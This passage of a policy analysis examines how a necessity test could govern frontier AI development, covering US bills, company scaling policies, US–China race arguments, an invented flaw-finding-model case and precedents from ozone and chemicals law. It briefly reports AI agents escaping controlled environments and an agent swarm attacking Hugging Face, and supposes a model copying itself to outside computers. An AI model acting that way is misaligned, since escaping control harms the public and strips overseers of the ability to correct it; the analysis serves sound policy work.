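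That ending gives the executive a great deal of control. The bill's sponsors want the pause to last until the rules are good, but the president would choose the people who write them. A president who opposed the pause could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules, while one who supported it could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts empty. Congress would have some influence through the budget and the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, but neither is a vote on whether to end the pause.

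A pause on modifying models could also stop useful work. Suppose a company discovers in the first month that its public model will help people make a biological weapon. The obvious response is to fine-tune the model to refuse, but that would be unlawful if the pause applied as The Standard describes. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it might not yet have enough staff. This is probably the strongest case for adding a necessity test to the bill. Congress could permit a change during the pause if it was needed to remove a known danger and withdrawing the model would not be enough.

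Once the pause ended, companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model and further approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. They would submit plans before starting development. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet, modify it or disable it.

These two approvals, one before development and one before deployment, would suit a necessity test well. An official could ask at the planning stage whether an existing model would achieve the same aim, before the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. However, the sponsors describe a safety standard, so officials would ask whether the plan was safe enough. Officials might add a question about alternatives when they wrote the detailed rules, but without clear instructions from Congress,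 a company that lost its authorisation over that question would have good reason to challenge the decision in court.

People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A court could also dissolve companies, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

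### Permission from Congress

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would give legislators the most direct role. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress to do business. Smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years.

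This is prior approval, but Congress would be approving the company rather than its development programmes. A company with a charter could start its riskiest training run nine years later without going back to Congress. The framework has a separate safety standard for individual systems, which applies once the company has built them. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

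Jayapal's threshold also depends on what a company is worth, which is a poor guide to danger. A $2 billion firm that sells scheduling software might need a vote of Congress, while a $900 million start-up could train a model that designs viruses and deal only with the federal authority. The framework does not yet define "AI company", so legislators could avoid some of these results when they write the bill.

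The charters would come with many conditions that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, and their boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Members of Congress could therefore refuse a charter because they disliked a company's labour practices, or grant one because its data centres employed their constituents, without having to decide whether a dangerous programme was needed.

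Jayapal modelled her framework on the oversight of national banks, whose history suggests that renewing a charter can become political. The bank at issue in *McCulloch v. Maryland* had a 20-year charter from Congress. Congress voted to renew it in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal and the charter expired four years later. If Congress had to pass a law to approve each AI company, a president could veto any approval.

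### Testing programmes and acceptable risk

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much lighter requirement in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A company would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced AI system, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and its tests would include attempts to defeat a model's safeguards with techniques that sophisticated attackers use.

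The company would comply by taking part and giving the department the information it asked for. It would not have to show that the system was needed, or even safe. This would be a weak control on a company determined to release a dangerous model, but it would give the government evidence that officials would need under any stricter rule. According to Congress Docket, the department would also help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence and propose options for government oversight, including nationalisation. Congress would decide whether to act on them.

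House Republican Jay Obernolte takes a third approach in a discussion draft. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms, along with independent organisations that verify developers' work. The phrase describes a safety standard, under which someone would have to decide how much risk reduction is enough.

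### Voluntary arrangements

The Trump administration has relied on companies to cooperate. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

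A company could ignore either arrangement without breaking the law, and Congress has no formal role in either. Early sharing might still help, since officials who learn about a dangerous model before its release could ask the company to delay it. But the sharing would come after most of the training, when the company has already taken many of the risks of development and has a finished product it wants to sell.

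| Measure | Trigger | Test | Who decides | Role of the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Police use of live facial recognition in public | Strictly necessary for a listed aim, and proportionate | Judge or independent authority | National parliament must first pass a law allowing it |
| ControlAI's draft: bans | Work towards superintelligence; automated AI research | None, because the ban is flat | Courts, after a prosecution | Votes on additions to the lists of banned skills and research |
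| ControlAI's draft: emergency directions | A dangerous skill that threatens national security | Minister must reasonably believe the direction is necessary | Home Secretary | Receives reasons when the minister renews a direction |
| Sanders–Casar bill, after the pause | Training with at least 10²⁵ operations | Compliance with safety rules | New federal department | Passes the law; the department handles individual models |
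| Jayapal's framework | Operating an AI company | Charter conditions, plus safety tests for high-risk systems | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new authority for the rest | Prior approval of the largest companies |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deploying an advanced system | Taking part in government tests | Department of Energy | Receives proposals for further oversight |
| June order and September accord | Release of advanced models; company safety controls | None, because both are voluntary | The companies | None |

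### What happens to the American bills

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. That includes the Sanders–Casar bill, which went to one committee in each house, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has been with the Senate commerce committee since September 2025. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his bill when the new Congress meets. Jayapal had not turned her framework into a bill by 28 November.

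In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up work on pending AI oversight bills, citing the escapes of AI agents from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills anyway and could change the wording then. Sanders and Casar might need only a few lines to add a necessity test, since their bill already requires companies to submit a plan and get authorisation before they begin development.

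## How would the test be applied to an AI development programme?

No regulator is known to have applied a necessity test to an AI programme, so the following case is fictional, and its figures are not estimates of real risks.

### An invented case

A laboratory asks to train a model that finds software flaws on its own, so that hospitals and power companies can fix them before attackers find them. It expects the model to cover 90% of the country's critical systems in 12 months. It also estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious loss of control, in which the model might copy itself to outside computers and attack systems that nobody asked it to test.

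The officials identify two less dangerous alternatives. A narrower model, which could read code but not connect to other computers, would cover 80% of critical systems in 12 months and 90% in 20 months. Its chance of a serious loss of control would be 1 in 20,000. Hiring more security staff would cover 60% in 12 months at almost no risk, but would still cover less than 90% after 20 months.

To apply the test, the officials need a target *q*, which is the share of critical systems to cover, and a deadline *T*. Let *C*(*x*, *T*) be the share that option *x* would cover by the deadline, and let *R*(*x*) be its risk. For simplicity, assume that a loss of control would do equal harm under every option, so the officials only have to compare probabilities. A programme *p* is necessary only if:

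- *C*(*p*, *T*) ≥ *q*, meaning that the programme itself reaches the target by the deadline; and
- there is no alternative *a* with *C*(*a*, *T*) ≥ *q* and *R*(*a*) < *R*(*p*), meaning that nothing less dangerous reaches the target by then.

The programme passes if the aim is to cover 90% of critical systems in 12 months, because the narrower model would reach only 80% and the extra staff only 60%. It fails if the aim is 80% in 12 months, because the narrower model would achieve that at a twentieth of the risk. It also fails if the aim is 90% in 20 months.

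| Aim | Options that achieve it | Is the programme necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in 12 months | Programme | Yes |
| 80% in 12 months | Programme, narrower model | No |
| 90% in 20 months | Programme, narrower model | No |
| 60% in 12 months | Programme, narrower model, more staff | No |
| 95% in 12 months | None | No, because it would miss the target |

### Who sets the target and the deadline

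The rows of the table differ only in the programme's aim. The model, its dangers and the alternatives stay the same, so whoever sets the target and the deadline largely decides the outcome of the necessity test.

The laboratory would prefer 90% in 12 months, and it could choose from many aims that only the programme achieves. With a 12-month deadline, the programme passes at any target above 80% and up to 90%. With a 90% target, it passes at any deadline from 12 months to just under 20 months. Asking for 81% instead of 80% is enough, so the laboratory doesn't have to lie. Officials should be suspicious of a target that exactly matches the applicant's own forecast.

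The rule also ignores how close an alternative comes. If there are 1,000 critical systems, the programme would cover 100 more of them than the narrower model after 12 months, and the narrower model would catch up by month 20. In return, the public would face 20 times the risk of a serious loss of control. More people would accept that risk if the 100 systems ran the electricity grid than if they ran payrolls. A proportionality requirement would make officials consider whether the earlier coverage justifies the added risk.

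Listing the permitted aims in the statute would help only a little, because an aim such as "protecting critical infrastructure" contains no number or date. A national cybersecurity agency could set both before any laboratory applied, using records of past attacks and of how long hospitals take to install fixes. Legislators could vote on those two figures to influence the decisions without studying every application.

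Officials also have to decide what counts as an alternative. Neither the narrower model nor the extra staff would cover 90% in 12 months, but the two together might. The staff would need to cover half of the 20% that the model missed. Even if they picked systems at random, the combination would cover about 92%. But the systems the model misses may also be the hardest for people, such as old hospital machines for which nobody has the code. If the staff could only cover systems that the model had already covered, the total would stay at 80%. The laboratory has little reason to suggest this combination, so officials have to look for it themselves.

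Under the reasoning in *McCann*, the test would also consider options the laboratory had in the past. If the laboratory could have started on the narrower model eight months ago, that model would now be on course to reach 90% by the deadline, and the shortage of time would be the laboratory's own fault. But if an official refused the programme for this reason, hospitals would bear the consequences of the laboratory's delay.

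All these figures are forecasts, and most would come from the applicant. The necessity test can tolerate fairly large errors in the risk estimates because it only requires ranking the options by risk. Experts could disagree about whether the programme's risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 and still agree that the narrower model was safer. Coverage has to be estimated much more accurately, since an error of a few percentage points can reverse the decision. To improve that estimate, the officials could have the laboratory run a small version of the narrower model on 50 hospital systems for a month before anyone trained the larger one.

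### A separate limit on risk

The rule only compares risks, so the programme would pass at "90% in 12 months" even if its chance of a serious loss of control were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Legislators who want a ceiling need a third condition, *R*(*p*) ≤ *L*, where *L* is a fixed limit, as in a safety standard. With *L* at 1 in 10,000, the officials would have to refuse the programme even if it were the only way to cover 90% of systems in 12 months. They could authorise the narrower model, but the last tenth of the systems would wait up to eight months longer. If *L* were 1 in 500, the programme would be under the ceiling but would still have to pass the necessity test.

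A ceiling on the risk from each programme does not limit the total risk. If officials authorised ten programmes, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%. With 50 programmes, it would be almost 5%. A legislature might therefore set an annual risk limit for all programmes together. This would also force officials to choose between applicants who had each shown that their work was necessary.

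The ceiling is harder to apply than the comparison because it depends on the actual level of risk. Officials can't calculate the odds of an AI system escaping control from a long record of past cases, as they can for car crashes. They would have to rely on a safety case, which would probably give a range, such as 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000. The statute should specify which end of that range has to be under the ceiling, because otherwise applicants will use the favourable end.

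Anthropic once set something like a ceiling for itself. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy defined levels of capability and the precautions needed at each level to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not take those precautions, but warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

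In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

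Companies can lift these ceilings when a competitor is close, which is also when they are most tempted to take risks. Their reasoning is understandable, since a careful developer that stops alone may only lose its customers to a careless one. A law would remove much of this problem at home by holding every domestic company to the same ceiling, but it would not bind foreign companies.

### When a rival is making progress

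Officials would ask the laboratory why it needed to finish in 12 months. Its best answer would probably be that a hostile state will have a similar model by then and will use it against hospitals that have not fixed their security flaws.

This argument has three premises:

1. The rival will succeed by about the date claimed, whether or not the laboratory goes ahead.
2. Matching the rival would reduce harm.
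3. Nothing less dangerous would be enough, including better defences, an international agreement and export controls.

If any of these is false, the rival's progress does not make the programme necessary.

People on both sides of the debate about slowing AI use some version of the argument. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The letter acknowledges that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for the ability to slow development later and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

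Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

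But Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He warned that if China took the lead, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

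### Will the rival succeed?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most useful estimates of China's progress. It puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American work.

The second figure starts from computing power. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up perhaps half of that lead through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They also save money by waiting until training data and techniques become cheaper, and some may steal secrets.

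These averages are rough, but they could decide the invented case. Suppose that the laboratory finishes its programme in month 12 and the rival follows seven months later. The hostile model arrives in month 19, one month before the narrower model would have covered 90% of critical systems, so the programme passes the test. Now suppose that no American company builds such a model. The rival has less to copy and might need until month 25. The narrower model reaches 90% five months before that, so the programme fails. In the first version, the programme passes because the laboratory's own work helped the rival finish sooner.

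Smaller changes would matter too. ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American companies often hold back their best models for months. If those two months were added to the first version, the rival would arrive in month 21, and the narrower model would be ready in time.

However, ChinaTalk notes that China seems to have copied American models most in coding by AI agents, where its own models come closest to them. That skill matters for finding software flaws, so the rival in this case might arrive sooner than the averages imply. American companies have also made copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

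The common assumption that China would keep its pace and overtake the United States looks too pessimistic. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would cost the United States part of its lead, but probably not all of it. If companies delayed releasing models instead, the gap might not shrink at all, since Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to copy.

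Officials should still be wary of anyone's confident claims about a rival. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had more.

### Would matching the rival reduce harm?

The second premise is fairly plausible for the flaw-finding model. If the laboratory finds a flaw in hospital software first and the hospital fixes it, the rival can no longer use that flaw. But a faster model helps little if the hospital takes a year to install the fix.

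Building a model to match a rival's also adds a risk of accidents. If each model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping control, building the second almost doubles the chance of at least one escape. Matching the rival reduces harm only if it prevents more damage from hostile attacks than it adds through accidents.

General claims about "leading in AI" are much harder to assess. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead would consist of. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. He argues that a lead matters when it gives one side a specific capability the other cannot counter, such as cyberattacks the other can neither detect nor recover from. A necessity test would need claims that specific, because officials cannot compare ways of achieving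 an aim as vague as staying ahead.

The case for building a dangerous system because a rival is building one looks weakest for superintelligence. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Alex Sobel argues that no country could possess and wield such a system, because nobody would control it, and that it would threaten the country that built it as much as everyone else. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, similarly argues that highly capable, general and autonomous AI would absorb power instead of giving it to its owner. If they are right, a country that matched its rival's programme would add a second danger without reducing the first.

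Aguirre's alternative is "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The narrower model in the invented case is an example. He believes such tools could provide most of what people want from advanced AI, including real defence. If he is right, many claims of necessity would fail, but his argument is a forecast that would need to be checked for each aim.

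Amodei disagrees about control. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. Bauschard sees an inconsistency, since Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that it will obey the state that owns it.

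Amodei could reply that both outcomes are possible and that a sensible government prepares for both. That is reasonable, but it makes the second premise depend on how likely the developer is to keep control. The applicant would need to show that likelihood before using a rival's progress to justify a system as powerful as superintelligence.

### Would anything less dangerous be enough?

Amodei himself proposes alternatives to racing. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His second essay backs three bills on these subjects and, according to Zvi, argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In a separate paper on AI leadership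 in 2028, Anthropic says the present task is largely to avoid squandering that advantage.

Export controls would weaken many applicants' claims, because each month they delay the rival gives the narrower model another month to catch up. On Amodei's own reasoning, a laboratory with a nine-month lead cannot say that it has no time for a safer method that takes eight months longer. The rival's progress gives the laboratory a reason to use the more dangerous method only if its lead is shorter than the extra time the safer method needs.

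An agreement with the rival would be a better alternative if each side could check that the other was complying, but this would be difficult. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

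*Pacing the Frontier* also acknowledges that the tools for a joint slowdown do not yet exist. A strict official might not count an agreement as an alternative, because nobody could negotiate and verify one in 12 months. But the same would be true next year if nobody started preparing. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. They argue that slowing AI has real drawbacks, including later medical cures, so they want governments to be able to slow it without committing to do so.

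Most of these alternatives are not available to the laboratory, which cannot sign a treaty or restrict chip exports. If the test covers only what the applicant could do, the third premise will often be true, because a company has few ways to restrain a foreign state. The premise becomes much harder to establish if the test covers what the government could do, but a company may then lose its authorisation because diplomats have been slow. The second reading is probably better, since the government acts for the public, which bears the risk. The statute should specify this reading, because a court might otherwise think it unfair to the applicant.

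### When each side cites the other

Suppose two rival countries adopt the same necessity test. A laboratory in the first points to a programme in the second and gets an authorisation. A laboratory in the second then cites that authorisation and gets one too. Officials in both countries may have applied the test honestly, but neither programme would have been necessary without the other.

The main objection to accepting a rival's progress as proof of necessity is that two countries can each use the other's programme to justify their own. If both hold back, neither has a reason to go ahead. That outcome is safer, but officials in one country cannot choose it alone.

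Public statements can have the same effect as authorisations. Amodei presented his September essay as a call for caution, but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper's complaint that the proposal was meant to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. A Chinese laboratory could cite the essay's support for chip controls as evidence that China must move faster. Bauschard describes a worse possibility from a 2025 FP Analytics report, that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage.

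The strongest reply is that some rivals will go ahead whatever anyone else does. An article in The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The model's result depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize.

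The model produces four kinds of race. In "Safe Harmony", both players pause. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the player behind uses the pause to race ahead.

The objection applies best to Trust, where inspections and other assurances could let both sides stop. In Subversion, the leader's restraint encourages the follower, so refusing an authorisation might make matters worse. The article says that Amodei's essay assumes Subversion and relies on export controls to keep the follower from catching up. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and restricting its chips does not increase that fear. The model is a simplified race between two players, so it is weak evidence about what Beijing would do. But it does suggest that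 sharing evidence of dangerous incidents could itself be a less dangerous alternative. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

Another reply is that a threat is real even if its target helped to create it. If the rival's model is going to attack hospitals in month 19, the hospitals need protection regardless of who started the race. This is true, and it limits how far officials can follow *McCann*, because refusing to let a government benefit from its own past mistakes would also harm patients. The objection is therefore most useful before either programme has begun, when a refusal can still affect what the rival does.

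### The American and British governments

President Trump's position would justify almost any programme. The New Indian Express reports that he rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Neither statement identifies a capability, a date or a point at which someone would have won. If officials accepted "winning" as an aim, every new programme would pass the necessity test, because there would always be another lead to gain or protect.

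The British government made a milder version of the argument in January 2026, when members of the House of Lords called for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Liz Lloyd, a junior technology minister, replied that the best protection against future AI harms was for Britain to pursue its ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). This might be a good reason to train British experts and buy British AI tools, but it does not show that Britain needs any particular dangerous system, or that existing models would not give it enough expertise.

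A country in Britain's position also has a weaker case than the United States for arguing that rivalry makes its programme necessary. The most advanced American companies are already ahead, so a British laboratory would have to show that its programme would reduce harm when a much larger American one was already under way.

An applicant would probably quote these statements, even though the politicians were speaking in public and did not have to meet a legal test. A statute could prevent vague claims from succeeding by requiring anyone who cited a rival as a reason for authorisation to identify the rival's expected capability, its likely arrival date, the harm it would do and the government measures that could delay it. Such an authorisation could also lapse if the rival stopped development or signed an agreement that inspectors could verify.

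Officials should get the evidence about the rival from someone other than the applicant. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere. A laboratory that says it must hurry because of China has a similar conflict of interest, since it will profit if officials believe it. Intelligence agencies have better information and less direct financial interest, but they keep much of their evidence secret, and defence ministries may want the model for themselves. Officials could therefore end up relying on a government assessment that neither the public nor most legislators are allowed to read.

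## How did necessity tests work for hazardous chemicals?

In 1992 the countries in the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, agreed on a necessity test for exceptions to their bans. Developed countries' exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide fell from about 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to none by 2026. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, was adopted in 2006 and has a similar test of whether alternatives exist. The EU's system has worked less well, and its courts have annulled two prominent authorisations because the European Commission had not properly checked for alternatives.

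### The essential-use rule

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* gives two conditions for an essential use:

- it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life;
- there is no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

Asthma inhalers that used CFC gas as a propellant met both conditions until manufacturers developed inhalers without CFCs. Hairspray with the same propellant would have failed the first condition. Even for an essential use, countries may produce more of a chemical only if existing and recycled stocks are too small and users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions.

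A company must apply through its government, which nominates the use. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a group of experts with specialist committees, recommends how much to allow, and the member countries then decide at their annual meeting. TEAP also considers which earlier uses no longer qualify.

TEAP has mostly recommended what governments asked for. For 2004 it supported all 378 tonnes that Russia requested and 83.5 of Ukraine's 98.7 tonnes, according to a summary from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

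The rule depends on a government knowing how much of a chemical it needs, which may soon be a problem for aviation. Aircraft use a gas called halon 1301 to put out fires, and TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) expects supplies to run out in 2035, give or take four years. It warns that individual countries will be unable to work out their yearly aviation needs, so the procedure may have to change.

### Methyl bromide

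Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers put into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it for most uses by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. Exceptions had to meet a separate "critical use" test, which TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) reproduces.

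This test had a similar condition on alternatives but a looser one on need. A government only had to determine that losing methyl bromide would cause "significant market disruption", and TEAP did not review that judgement. For example, a shortage of strawberries could disrupt the market for them, even though it would be hard to argue that strawberries are critical for the functioning of society.

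In the United States, growers applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the government decided what to nominate. Each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The table combines TEAP's figures for the United States with figures from EPA's *Methyl Bromide* on the stocks American companies held.

| Year | Requested (tonnes) | Granted (tonnes) | Share granted | Stocks at end of year (tonnes) |
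|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 89% | 9,974 |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 86% | 7,941 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 91% | 6,458 |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 83% | 4,271 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 86% | 3,064 |
| 2010 | 3,299 | 3,235 | 98% | 1,803 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 86% | 1,249 |
| 2012 | 1,188 | 994 | 84% | 627 |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 81% | 357 |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 100% | 158 |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 100% | |
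| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 100% | |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 0% | |

The countries sometimes granted more than TEAP's committee recommended, though TEAP's yearly figures do not include the recommended amounts. For 2008, the countries granted the United States more methyl bromide than the committee had advised, according to Beyond Pesticides' *Montreal Protocol Nations Grant U.S. Methyl Bromide Uses Despite Ban* (2006). The EPA then authorised only 4,813.5 tonnes, some of it from stocks, according to PCT's *EPA authorizes critical uses of methyl bromide for 2008*.

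The last exemption for any country allowed a strawberry nursery in Canada 2.85 tonnes in 2025. The committee recommended the full amount, and the countries granted it in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, where they also noted Canada's commitment not to request an exemption for 2026.

### Why the exemptions shrank

The American decline came mostly from smaller requests rather than refusals. The United States cut its requests by 98% between 2005 and 2016, and the countries granted about 88% of the tonnes it requested from 2005 to 2017.

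The countries did not apply the condition on stocks very strictly either. At the end of 2004 American companies held 12,994 tonnes, more than the whole exemption for 2005, but they still produced or imported another 7,613 tonnes for critical uses that year. TEAP rightly notes that stocks are private property and may not be available to the growers who need them, but a strict reviewer would have asked why so little of the 12,994 tonnes could reach those growers.

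The test may have been stricter than the high share granted suggests, because governments learned to ask for less. A committee paper for MBAO, an annual research conference on methyl bromide alternatives, advised that a government had a better chance if it reduced its request before submitting it. In one example from the paper, Japan asked for 4.984 tonnes to treat chestnuts in 2012, but it had already registered another fumigant and farmers could start training to use it. The committee recommended 3.489 tonnes.

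EPA's *2007 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* attributes the agency's smaller request for 2007 largely to new alternatives on the market. The EPA had an interest in making its request look reasonable, but Canada's experience supports the explanation. The nursery on Prince Edward Island received 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020. The annual review did not reduce that amount while the island's government kept rejecting the main chemical alternatives over groundwater concerns. Requests fell later, as the nursery developed ways to grow plants without soil.

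Chloropicrin was one of the rejected alternatives. The island allowed farmers to use a mixture of two-thirds methyl bromide and one-third chloropicrin, but not chloropicrin alone. TEAP's committee pointed out that a survey had found no chloropicrin in the groundwater, and concluded that the nursery could use it if the authorities agreed. The need for methyl bromide therefore came partly from a rule that the authorities could have changed.

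Annual review still mattered, because it reduced exemptions as new alternatives became available. Countries had agreed to avoid any increase in use, and the committee started from the most recent exemption. From 2006 onwards, the United States asked each year for less than it had received for the year before. Developed countries also had to show that they had research programmes on alternatives. The alternatives probably explain most of the reduction, but the rules gave governments reasons to look for them and to stop asking for methyl bromide once they were ready.

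Exemptions also depended on how willing governments were to keep requesting them. The European Community's exemptions fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009, eight years before the United States reached zero under the same test, although their crops and climates also differed.

Use fell more slowly than the exemption figures suggest, because growers could also use old stocks. A larger problem is that the treaty never applied the test to quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests in traded goods. Countries still used about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for this in 2024, according to TEAP, and the amount in the atmosphere has stopped falling. The United States is the only country that also counts soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine. In 2009 it reported using up to 1,476 tonnes for this, about a third of its critical-use exemption for that year.

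Some alternatives were dangerous in other ways. Sulfuryl fluoride can replace methyl bromide for treating wood and buildings, but it has 4,480 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. To rank such options by danger, officials sometimes have to decide how much climate damage to accept for a healthier ozone layer.

### Authorisation under REACH

REACH requires authorisation for listed substances that may cause cancer or other serious harm. A company can obtain it by showing that it adequately controls the risk, which is a safety standard. If it cannot, Article 60(4) requires it to show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Article 60(4) therefore combines a risk-benefit test with the central question of a necessity test, which is whether there is an alternative.

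Committees at the European Chemicals Agency give opinions on each application. The European Commission then drafts a decision and can adopt it with the support of a qualified majority of member states, but the European Parliament has no vote.

The Commission appears to have refused only a few applications. ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, an open letter from two campaign groups, accuses the Commission of having been lenient from the start.

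Sweden successfully challenged one authorisation, for lead chromate pigments used in road-marking paint. The EU's General Court annulled it in March 2019 because the Commission had made a legal error in examining whether alternatives were available. The Court of Justice upheld that finding in February 2021, as VATupdate's *ECJ Research and Technological Development C-389/19 P Commission vs Sweden* (2021) reported. The Commission had not verified, as it was required to, that alternatives were unavailable for the various uses.

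### Parliament against the Commission

The European Parliament brought the second challenge. Chromium trioxide gives metal a hard coating that resists rust, but it can cause cancer. The EU put it on the authorisation list in 2013, and a group of companies applied together to keep using it.

In March 2019 Parliament passed a non-binding resolution objecting to the Commission's draft authorisation, but the Commission granted the authorisation in December 2020. *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission* (Hunter, 2021) reports that Parliament's legal affairs committee promised to go to court in the same week as the lead chromate ruling. Parliament then sued. It had to argue that the authorisation was unlawful, because judges would not overturn it merely for being unwise.

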